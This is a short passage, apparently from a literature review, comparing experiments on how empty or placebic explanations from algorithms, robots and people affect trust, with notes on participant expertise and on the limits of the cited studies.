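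The experiments on algorithms give only hints about how people's knowledge changes the effect of an empty explanation. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree, but most of those links were valid. The robot's unlabelled numbers impressed people both with and without a background in AI, for different reasons. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to people with no expertise in machine learning or retirement benefits.

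Lee and colleagues ran the only experiment in the table that varied whether a human or an AI gave the reason, and they reported no clear effect of the empty reason for either. An empty reason worked at the copying machine and didn't work for many programs, but this apparent contrast comes from comparing different experiments.
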